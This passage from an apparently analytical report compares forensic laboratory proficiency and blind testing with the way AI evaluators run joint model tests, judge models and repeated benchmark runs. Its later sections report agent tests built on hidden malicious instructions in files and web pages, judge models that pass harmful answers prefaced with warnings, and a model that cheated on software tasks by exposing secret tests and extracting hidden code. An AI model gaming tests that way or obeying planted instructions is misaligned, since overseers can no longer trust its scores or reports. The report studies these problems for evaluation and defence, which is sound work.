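(The table leaves out 40 firearms cases in which a second examiner knowingly repeated the work without seeing the first one's conclusions.) Houston's record is therefore strong evidence about blood alcohol and drugs, but provides very little evidence about DNA. Even in toxicology, the evidence is weaker for samples without alcohol than for samples with it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 228 samples with alcohol and 89 without for the period to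 July 2018. The false-positive rate, which matters most to a sober driver, could still be as high as 3.3% with no mistakes on the 89 samples.

The record also depends on what the quality division counts as satisfactory. A blood alcohol result passes if the target falls within its stated uncertainty, so, as with the zeta score, a laboratory could pass more easily by stating a larger uncertainty. A fingerprint processing case passes even if the technician develops no prints, as long as they used the right sequence of techniques. This is fair to the technician, because touching a crowbar doesn't always leave a usable print, but it means that "satisfactory" in these cases describes the procedure more than the result.

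In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, and the analyst's drug test ruined the chance of getting prints. In another, an analyst captured only parts of the text messages on a phone. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases but still counted zero unsatisfactory cases. A detective waiting for the fingerprints or the messages would probably have called these errors.

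The difference matters most in firearms. Examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope and decide whether the same gun fired them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, analysed 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021. No examiner matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. But examiners could also answer "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepted if the marks on the items justified it:

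| True answer | Comparisons | Correct conclusion | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

Sometimes the evidence supports only an inconclusive answer. The quality division deliberately included poor items and guns that mark bullets badly, and two guns of the same model can leave marks too similar for examiners to tell apart easily. Examiners called 62% of bullet comparisons inconclusive, against 22% for cartridge cases. Still, a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet would have received a clear exclusion in only about a quarter of these comparisons, which a zero error rate doesn't reveal.

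In eight of the 40 cases with a second examiner, the two examiners first reached different conclusions, then discussed the evidence until they agreed. The final report in such a case does not show that they initially disagreed.

### Why blind tests are rare

Houston's staff identified 51 of the blind cases, some of them from small details, and the quality division learned from each one. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the division's staff began to write with their weaker hand. One batch of blood kits stood out because its case numbers were nearly consecutive. A fingerprint technician objected that nobody holds a crowbar the way the prints suggested. One firearms examiner correctly identified a blind case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

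Analysts who recognize a blind case but don't report it make the results look better than they are. To encourage reporting, the laboratory's director gives a $10 gift card to anyone who correctly reports a blind case and collects $1 from anyone who guesses wrong. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* credits this game with winning over the staff. Firearms examiners at a Dutch police laboratory also recognized some blind cases in 2015 and 2016. They spotted three of 21 among 779 real cases, because each of the three combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which real requests seldom did.

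EPA's contractors faced the same difficulty with paint. Proficiency test paint is a fine powder, but inspectors normally send in chips with bits of wall attached, so the customers had to describe the powder as paint scraped from brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. EPA left out soil because a laboratory used to receiving 5 to 10 grams would notice a 1-gram sample.

The materials for blind tests cost less than one might expect. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind cases in 2018, almost all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on open proficiency tests. Seized drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy were free. Labour is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind testing programme needs at least two full-time staff, which is a lot for a laboratory with ten analysts.

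The laboratory also can't run blind tests alone. Houston needed the police to provide case numbers, officers' names and access to their records, and the county sheriff to allow five invented people at a time in the local fingerprint database. It couldn't get a similar arrangement for the national DNA database, so its blind DNA cases stop before the search. An outside organiser would have to reproduce the local forms, packaging and habits of every laboratory it tested. EPA found that many customers were too small or too short of money to help, and it had to pay for the analysis of the test samples.

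Open tests are simpler to run but may also be easier to pass. The *Interpol review of fingermark composition and visualization 2022-2025* describes a European project whose members bought commercial fingerprint tests and tried them in their own laboratories. They judged the market positively overall, but found that the tests' difficulty didn't reflect the complexity of real cases.

### Do accredited laboratories score better?

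Differences in proficiency test scores between accredited and unaccredited laboratories are hard to interpret as evidence of accreditation's value, because laboratories choose whether to apply. Suppose there are 100 careful laboratories, which get 4% of results wrong, and 100 careless ones, which get 16% wrong. If 80 of the careful ones and 20 of the careless ones obtain accreditation, the accredited group will get 6.4% wrong and the others 13.6%. Accreditation would appear to halve the error rate even though it didn't change how any laboratory worked.

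A customer choosing between laboratories may not care what causes the difference, since picking an accredited one more than halves the risk either way. The cause matters much more to a regulator who plans to make accreditation compulsory, because if the difference arises from careful laboratories being more likely to apply, forcing careless ones to apply will raise their costs without lowering the error rate, unless the assessors turn them away.

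Accreditation and good open scores can also go together by definition, because EPA doesn't recognise a laboratory that fails its open proficiency tests. A fairer comparison would use blind samples, or follow the same laboratories from before they applied until some years afterwards.

Comparisons over successive rounds have a related problem, because weak laboratories may drop out. If a scheme starts with 50 careful and 50 careless laboratories, with the same error rates as before, the average error rate is 10%. If 30 of the careless ones leave after a bad round, the average falls to 7.4%, which the organiser could easily mistake for improvement. The organiser should report separately the scores of the laboratories that stayed, and give the earlier scores of those that left.

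The blind rounds of the EPA pilot tested the same laboratories over a few months, and their performance didn't change significantly. That isn't surprising, since nobody had told them about their mistakes. But it suggests that their good scores in open tests before the pilot didn't reflect a general improvement that would carry over into routine work.

Laboratories that volunteer may also differ from those that don't. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both open and blind samples to fifty commercial laboratories as part of an effort to write accreditation guidelines, and all fifty had agreed to take part. A laboratory that doubts its own results has good reason to decline, or to stay out of open schemes, as half of American drug-screening laboratories had in 1986.

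Accredited laboratories sometimes make gross mistakes even in an open round. EPA's pilot used material from a round in which 118 recognised laboratories had measured paint containing about 0.65% lead. Their results averaged 0.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.88. After the organiser replaced the most extreme 5% of results at each end with less extreme ones, the standard deviation was 0.04. A single laboratory reporting about 10% lead would explain almost all of the difference. Even if the other 117 were excellent, that laboratory's customer would have stripped paint that was probably harmless, or at least far less contaminated than reported.

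### False data from inside a laboratory

Randox Testing Services tested blood and other samples for British police forces at a Manchester laboratory accredited for toxicology. In January 2017 the company told the police that someone there might have manipulated quality control results, which show whether a batch of tests worked. The police had to review about 10,000 cases, most of them traffic offences such as drug-driving, and courts overturned dozens of convictions. Most of the samples that other laboratories retested supported the original result.

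The company reported the problem itself, after assessors' visits and proficiency tests had failed to reveal it. Between visits, assessors depend on the laboratory's own control charts. If somebody has altered the figures to make failed batches look acceptable, the charts will look better than those of an honest laboratory with the same instruments. Assessors could compare the printed results with the instrument's original electronic files, but they would need time and a reason to choose the right batch.

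A chemist can also invent results. Annie Dookhan, who worked at a Massachusetts state laboratory, reported results for drug samples she hadn't tested and added drugs to samples that had tested negative. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that courts dismissed charges in 36,000 drug cases, and argues that a programme like Houston's would deter or expose such a chemist.

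Blind samples would help, but the choice of samples matters. Suppose a chemist invents one result in ten and receives 50 blind samples a year. She will almost certainly invent a result for at least one of them, but if she writes "cocaine" for every white powder, she will usually be right. If only a fifth of the blind samples contain something other than what she would guess, the chance of catching her within a year is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The chance rises quickly if more of the samples look like cocaine but aren't. Blind samples would be less useful against manipulation like that suspected in Manchester, because a result can be correct even when the control data behind it are false.

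### Wrong negatives in Wolverhampton

In September 2021, people in south-west England began to notice that they were testing positive for COVID-19 at home and then negative at a laboratory. Many of their samples had gone to a private laboratory in Wolverhampton run by Immensa. Health officials suspended testing there on 12 October and at first estimated that about 43,000 people had received false negatives. They later revised this to about 39,000 and traced the error to the threshold the laboratory had set for calling a sample positive.

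UKAS had not accredited the laboratory, although the government at first announced that it had. The case shows that even a customer as large as the government can get a laboratory's accreditation status wrong, although looking it up in the accreditation body's public list takes a few minutes. Because the laboratory was not accredited, the case isn't evidence that accreditation fails.

The checks the government relied on to supervise its contractor didn't stop the wrong results for more than a month. Patients and local doctors used home tests to find the fault, even though these are less sensitive than the laboratory's test. One mismatch means little, because a home test can be wrong. But when positive home tests across a whole region are followed by negative laboratory results, a common cause is much more likely than thousands of separate mistakes.

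The laboratory's own records could have given an earlier warning. If 8% of samples in an area are positive, a laboratory that tests 1,000 a day should find about 80 positives, give or take 17 on most days. If it finds only 40, chance is an implausible explanation even after one day. The laboratory may be receiving samples from a healthier area, so someone would have to compare its results with those of other laboratories that serve similar places, or send some of its samples to one of them. This check takes little work because the results already exist and no analyst needs to handle a fake sample. But it requires many similar samples, which an AI evaluator that tests a few models a year doesn't have.

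### Why Houston did better than the lead laboratories

Blind tests found unacceptable results in 18% of blood samples and 11% of dust and paint samples tested for lead, but in none of Houston's 901 cases. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The laboratories testing for lead had to report a number within fixed limits and failed if they did not, whatever the reason. Houston's quality division judged its own colleagues, and accepted inconclusive answers and cases where the correct procedure produced no result.

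That can't explain why the toxicology tests, which had a numerical target, produced no failures in 381 cases. Those results come from one laboratory, and a laboratory that volunteers for years of blind testing is unlikely to be typical. Measuring alcohol in a tube of blood may also be easier than getting all the lead out of a dust wipe. The tests also differed in what staff knew. Houston's analysts knew that about one case in twenty might be a fake, and could win a gift card by looking closely. The lead laboratories had no such warning. If the warning makes analysts treat every sample with the care that others reserve for open tests, Houston's customers get better results, but its record doesn't show how an accredited laboratory performs without such a programme.

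The best evidence on that point is still the EPA pilot, which is small and about 25 years old. Its laboratories had passed an audit and an open test, but 11% of their routine results were outside the limits. At that rate, an inspector who sends in forty wipes from a housing block would get back four or five results that may be badly wrong, and the report would not show which ones.

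## What happened when several AI evaluators tested the same model

Joint exercises between government institutes are the closest that AI evaluators have come to such comparisons. Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and remain its members. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Members ran a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual exercise in February 2025 and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. No fourth exercise appears to have followed.

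### A wrong score in school mathematics

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The institutes used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They knew that models already scored near the maximum on at least two of these, but this didn't matter much because they wanted to learn how to test together. Their staff met weekly and wrote down their settings.

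One benchmark was GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 word problems in school mathematics. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Institute | First score | Score after shared debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | unchanged |
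| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | unchanged |

The three institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to answer parsing and token limits. During parsing, the harness finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the key. If the model writes "$1,200" and the harness accepts only "1200", a correct answer counts as wrong. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and a limit on their number can cut off long reasoning before it reaches the answer.

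Singapore's first score corresponds to about 133 wrong answers and its corrected score to about 50. About 83 of the 133 apparent mistakes, more than 60%, therefore came from the test procedure rather than the model's arithmetic. Singapore found the fault because two other institutes had higher scores. An evaluator working alone on an unreleased model would have had much less reason to look for a fault.

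The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after the debugging. The 3.4-point figure is a better guide to how much independent evaluators' scores might differ, since most published evaluations aren't jointly checked for errors. But three institutes are far too few to estimate that spread well.

### The same questions, question by question

The ± values on GSM8K match the standard errors expected from the number of questions alone. For the US score, √(0.964 × 0.036/1,319) is about 0.5 percentage points, and the same formula gives 0.6 for the UK. Each ± value is therefore one standard error rather than two, and it reflects chance variation but not errors from a parser that rejects correct answers.

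After the debugging, the US institute's score was still 1.6 points above the UK institute's. The errors in the two scores aren't independent, because both institutes asked the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8, and the gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline significant by the usual standard.

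A paired comparison avoids this problem by counting only the questions that one institute's run got right and the other's got wrong. The US run missed about 48 questions and the UK run about 69. The gap of 21 questions could be weak or strong evidence of a real difference, depending on how many of the misses were the same:

| Missed in both runs | Missed only in the UK run | Missed only in the US run | Gap in standard errors |
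|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 48 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 39 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 |

The last column of the table is 21 divided by the square root of the number of questions missed in only one run. The model probably missed many of the same questions in both runs, so I expect the true figure to be nearer the bottom of the table than the top. The UK's different worked examples may explain the gap, since the two institutes that shared examples scored only 0.2 points apart, or about three questions. Nobody can do this calculation if evaluators publish only a total.

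### A gap of nineteen standard errors

The institutes disagreed much more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage and the model should decline to give one. This time they wrote different prompts on purpose, to see how much it mattered:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
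| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | yes | prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The F1 score measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model replies "Denver Broncos football team", half of the reply's words are correct (50% precision) and it includes every word of the correct answer (100% recall). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 67%. Extra words therefore lower the score even when the answer is correct. The US institute's prescriptive instructions may have improved the model's reading comprehension, its adherence to the answer format, or both.

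SQuAD's public development set has 11,873 questions. If the institutes used all of them, the number of questions again accounts for the ± values, since √(0.733 × 0.267/11,873) is about 0.4 points and the US figure comes to 0.3. (The formula treats each answer as right or wrong. Partial credit would make the error slightly smaller.)

The US score is 9.4 points above the UK's. If the errors are independent, the difference is 9.4/√(0.4² + 0.3²), or about 19 standard errors. Proficiency tests use the same kind of ratio, called a zeta score, and the threshold for action is 3. A paired comparison would also show a large difference, of between 15 and 33 standard errors if every answer were either right or wrong, depending on how many questions both runs got wrong.

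The stated uncertainty therefore leaves out the largest source of variation, the choice of method. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the standard error of any one score. If the UK institute had included a component of that size and doubled the total, as a laboratory would, it would have reported 73.3 ± 9.4, a range that only just reaches the US score. The 4.7 is itself a poor estimate, because with three results the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30. It also isn't a reproducibility figure in the strict sense, because the institutes didn't follow one written method.

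A symmetrical range may also be the wrong way to express this uncertainty. Even if no institute made a mistake, a score can be too low or too high depending on the measurand. If the measurand is what Llama can do when someone prompts it well, the scores from the two basic prompts are too low, and 82.7 is closer but could still be too low. If it is how Llama performs for a user who types a plain instruction, 82.7 is probably too high.

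The US score could be too high on either definition because the US institute spent extra time optimising its prompts for SQuAD. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends tuning prompts on one part of the data, typically 70–80% of the items, and keeping the rest for the final score. With thousands of questions, the benefit from luck would be small, far less than 9 points, but on a set of fifty expensive tasks it could be substantial.

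Only the US institute ran the pilot's third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the difference may come from the test setup, because the institute gave its worked examples of reasoning in English for every language.

### One evaluator with two harnesses

A single evaluator can produce an even larger gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, similar to small video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's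 context (the text available to it at one time).

The difference of 37 points is about four times the gap between the US and the UK on SQuAD, even though the same organisation tested the same model on the same benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own context features. The two scores are on different bases, like lead per kilogram of flour as sold and lead per kilogram of dry flour, but unlike the lead figures, they can't be converted into each other.

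If two evaluators had each used a different harness and published one score, readers would probably have concluded that one of them was incompetent, or that the one with the higher score was too close to OpenAI. Because the foundation published both scores and named the harnesses, readers can see that the procedure caused the difference.

### When a model marks the answers

Safety tests often lack answer keys like those of GSM8K and SQuAD, because someone has to decide whether a response is harmful. Evaluators increasingly leave that decision to a judge model. The multilingual exercise provides better evidence about judge models than about evaluators.

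*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Institutes with native speakers then each judged the responses in one to three languages. Japan and Australia also ran separate tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

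The native speakers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaking. The judge model's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they differed on 5% or less.

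An overall rate of disagreement can hide a serious bias. Japan's institute published a fuller breakdown for 400 prompts:

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge model | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to annotators but not to the judge model | 0 | 0 |

The judge and the annotators disagreed about whether a response was acceptable for only 10% of Model 1's responses and 5% of Model 2's. But in every disagreement, the judge accepted a response that the annotators had found unacceptable, and it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and almost two thirds of Model 2's. An evaluator that relied on this judge alone would have reported that 10% of Model 1's responses were unacceptable, compared with the annotators' 20%. The judge's most common error was to accept a response that began with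 a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

An evaluator can correct for this bias without having people read everything. Suppose it has 4,000 responses like Model 1's. The judge marks all of them and finds 10% unacceptable. People mark a random 400 and find 20% unacceptable, so the evaluator adds 10 points to the judge's figure for the whole set. This technique is called prediction-powered inference, and NAAIMES mentions it as an option. Here it would give 20% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 from the 400 human judgements alone. The gain is modest because the judge is poor. A better judge would give a more precise estimate with the same 400 human judgements.

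The method assumes that the human labels are right, which is also doubtful. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu had only one. French and English annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on responses with much the same content, because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable. The Japanese institute reports that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own, so the real disagreement between the judge and the annotators could be larger than the published figures.

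### Agents are harder to mark

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on agents, which are models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the annotation sheet.

The strand on fraud and leaks covered nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent but either led the agent to a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions or were easy to handle unsafely. Singapore again ran the main tests, on two unnamed models. France and Korea tried variations, such as a different prompt for the judge.

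Annotators judged that one agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. These pass rates reflect ability as well as safety, because an agent that tried to do an innocent task and failed for technical reasons didn't pass. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. In Farsi, Canadian annotators thought the agents sometimes looked safe only because they couldn't follow the hidden instructions. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The French institute concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each type of task.

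Two judge models marked the same work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In the worst languages, the judges did roughly as badly as an evaluator that marked every task "fail". Such an evaluator would have disagreed with the annotators on about 35% of tasks, because the two agents together passed about 35%.

The judges disagreed with people more often here than in the multilingual exercise, but the models, tasks and languages had all changed. Agents' work is probably harder to mark, because harm may occur at any of many steps. Hiding the judges' verdicts from the annotators may also have caused some of the increase.

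### Three institutes and two hacking benchmarks

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the same two open models, E and F, on the same 119 security puzzles from the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. They all started with the same settings: ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, tools for running commands and Python programs, and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.7. Each institute then varied different settings.

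Sharing the work this way was sensible, but it made the institutes hard to compare. If only one institute varied the temperature and its servers had a fault, the fault would look like an effect of temperature. The shared baseline might reveal the fault, but the analysts' preferred statistical model had terms for the benchmark, the task, the tested model and the settings, and none for the institute that ran the test.

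The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. At a temperature of 1.0 with the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. The analysts found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra solutions. Higher temperatures made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F. (The recommendations at the end of the strand attribute this to the two models the other way round, but the detailed results support the version given here.)

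These small effects are consistent with the large ones in the pilot, because here the institutes changed one setting at a time in a harness they had already agreed on, whereas on SQuAD they had written their prompts separately. Evaluators in the field are more like the SQuAD case, because they usually differ in the harness, prompts, tools and scoring all at once. The two models also had little to gain from a higher token limit, because Model F often gave up early and Model E repeated itself until the tokens ran out. A stronger model might use the extra tokens well, in which case a low limit would understate its ability.

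The analysts also found faults in the test environment. They searched the Intercode transcripts for signs such as missing files and failed connections, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", and the analysts attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so the environment did not cause every such failure.

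The analysts found the mistake by reading transcripts. Comparing evaluators' scores wouldn't have exposed these faults, because all three institutes could have copied the wrong file name and underestimated the model by the same amount. Laboratories with the same badly calibrated instrument likewise agree on wrong results.

### Companies that tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic ran its own safety tests on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also included some of its own models for comparison. Because both evaluators tested some of the same models, the exercise resembles an interlaboratory comparison.

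The companies used different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. If Anthropic had found o3 worrying and OpenAI had not, Anthropic's scenarios might have been harder or concerned another kind of behaviour, or one of the companies might have done the work badly. The results can't show which explanation is right, just as a lead result from one laboratory and an arsenic result from another can't show which laboratory is more accurate. To compare the evaluators, both would have to run the same test on the same model. For example, OpenAI could also have run Anthropic's tests on o3, and the two companies could have exchanged results only after both had finished.

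The cross-tests were also useful because a developer can miss a problem that its own tests don't cover, and a competitor with different tests is more likely to find it.

### Method development without a right answer

None of these exercises was a proficiency test. The organisers set no assigned value for Llama's score on SQuAD, and no limit beyond which an institute would have failed. The answer keys gave the right answer to each question but didn't establish what the model's score should be. The institutes also worked together throughout the pilot, and Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others' scores. In a proficiency test, the organiser would have kept 89.9 as Singapore's result and asked for corrective action.

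They weren't collaborative studies either, since those need a settled written method. They were most like the ruggedness tests that ASTM recommends before such a study. The institutes described the work in a similar way, saying they were more interested in methods than in scores, so it would be unfair to treat Singapore's parser as evidence about that institute's competence. For the same reason, the pilot isn't evidence that the three institutes are competent or that their other results would agree.

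The US institute isn't listed as a participant in the multilingual exercise or the agent exercise. The three institutes whose SQuAD scores differed so much therefore haven't repeated the comparison in a joint exercise to see whether their scores are now closer.

The Network has since turned to writing guidance. After the San Diego meeting, its members agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that uncertainty estimates are critical, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They completed their first best-practice document in July 2026. It covers automated tests of models and mostly leaves agents to other publications, but UK AISI expects the next round of work to focus on agents (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

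Several of the recommendations address problems that arose in the exercises. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators score all outputs by the same criteria, but let prompts differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. It also recommends checking judge models against human judgements and keeping full logs. It warns that companies serving the same model may run it differently, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Two evaluators who report testing the same model may therefore have tested slightly different items, like laboratories that received packets from a badly mixed batch.

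One recommendation for catching a badly served model is that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This would probably have caught the problem with Singapore's parser, but it could also introduce bias. Suppose a developer reports 96% using a parser that is too lenient, and the correct figure is 90%. An evaluator with a sound parser gets 90%, sees the discrepancy and looks for a mistake. Another evaluator copies the lenient parser, gets 96% and looks no further. If the first evaluator eventually loosens its parser too, all three will agree on the wrong score. Evaluators can reduce this risk by hand-checking a random sample of answers, including some the harness marked correct, before they look at anyone else's score.

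## Could a shared model serve as a proficiency test?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes proficiency tests for AI evaluators but doesn't name a test item. The obvious candidate is a shared model, such as the joint exercises used. Like the packets of rice flour, it would have to be the same for every participant, stay unchanged until the last one has finished, and have an assigned value that the organiser can defend.

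### The same model for everyone

An open model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, is in one respect a better test item than flour, because all copies of a file are identical. The organiser can publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and each participant can check its own copy in minutes. With flour, the organiser has to test ten packets for differences, and the flour can absorb water in the post.

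Identical files can still behave differently when participants run them. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight has 16 bits, and 35 gigabytes if each has 4. A participant short of hardware will be tempted to store the weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation and makes the model somewhat less accurate. Different processors can also round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The effect on any one calculation is tiny, but when two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

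The organiser can reduce these differences by specifying the precision and the software. It can also have each participant first run fifty fixed prompts, with the randomness turned off, and compare the answers with the organiser's. A stricter option is to run the model on one shared server. That would exclude tools that read the model's internal workings, and the round would no longer test whether participants can run a model properly themselves.

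Models that participants can reach only through a developer's service are much worse test items, because the developer can change or withdraw them during the round. Judge models have the same problem. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks for mental health support chatbots. They couldn't fully reproduce one, MentalChat16K, because two companies had retired its judge models. When newer models from those companies marked the same answers, the scores fell on nearly every measure, most of all on empathy and active listening. On another benchmark, where the original judge was still available, they got almost the same results as the original study.

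A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Sprigler and colleagues' scores for two open models differed from the published scores by more than a point on some measures. They think this is probably because the versions now available behave differently from the ones in the original study. A published hash would have shown whether the files were the same.

Participants can also look up other people's scores for a well-known open model, as they can look up the value of a certified reference material. The organiser could avoid this by writing new tasks, or by training the model a little further and keeping the result private until the round ends.

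### How many runs to average

A participant that tests the same model twice can get quite different scores. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench 23 times without changing the configuration. The benchmark has 95 tasks that require an agent to use software tools, and a judge model decides whether the agent succeeded. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

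Some of this variation came from the agent, which didn't do the same thing every time, and some came from the scoring. For each task, one call to a language model writes a fresh list of what a good solution must contain, and a second call marks the agent's work against that list. The same work can therefore pass under one list and fail under another. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the whole process each time, so their figures don't show how much of the variation came from the scoring.

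The spread between runs suggests that something may have affected many tasks at once. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. It would be lower if some tasks were easier than others, as they surely are. The observed standard deviation was 5.4 points, although with 23 runs the excess could be chance. If a shared cause such as a slow server is responsible, adding tasks to each run won't average it out, and participants will need separate runs on different days.

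How many runs are enough depends on how large an error the organiser tolerates. Suppose readers of AI evaluations can live with an error of up to 15 points. An action signal comes at three standard deviations, so the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, σpt, is 5. ISO 13528 applies its usual limit here as well, which is that the random error in a participant's reported result should be no more than 0.3σpt. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of 5.4/√n, so:

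5.4/√n ≤ 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which gives n ≥ (5.4/1.5)² ≈ 13

Each participant would have to run the benchmark 13 times and report the average. The number rises quickly if readers need more precise results:

| Largest tolerable error (points) | σpt | Runs to average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 13 |
| 9 | 3 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 81 |

These numbers are rough because the 5.4 is an estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from 4.2 to 7.6, so a σpt of 5 could require from 8 to 26 runs. Another benchmark or model would need its own estimate.

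Skipping the repeat runs would make the round unfair. Suppose competent evaluators' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5, which matches σpt. If each evaluator reports a single run, their results will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.4, and about 4% of them will get an action signal, compared with 0.3% if there were no run-to-run variation. Averaging 13 runs lowers the rate to 0.4%. More runs won't correct for a harness that rejects right answers, because the same error affects every run.

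### What counts as a success

Participants also have to agree on what they are measuring, and one evaluation shows how much can depend on a single scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time.

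The model often cheated. In some tasks, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

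Three evaluators with the same transcripts could therefore report 11, 71 and over 270 hours without anyone making a mistake. The organiser might not detect this disagreement from the usual scores. Both intervals are so wide that, on a logarithmic scale, 11.3 and 71 hours differ by only about one combined standard error. This gives a zeta score of about 1, which is a pass.

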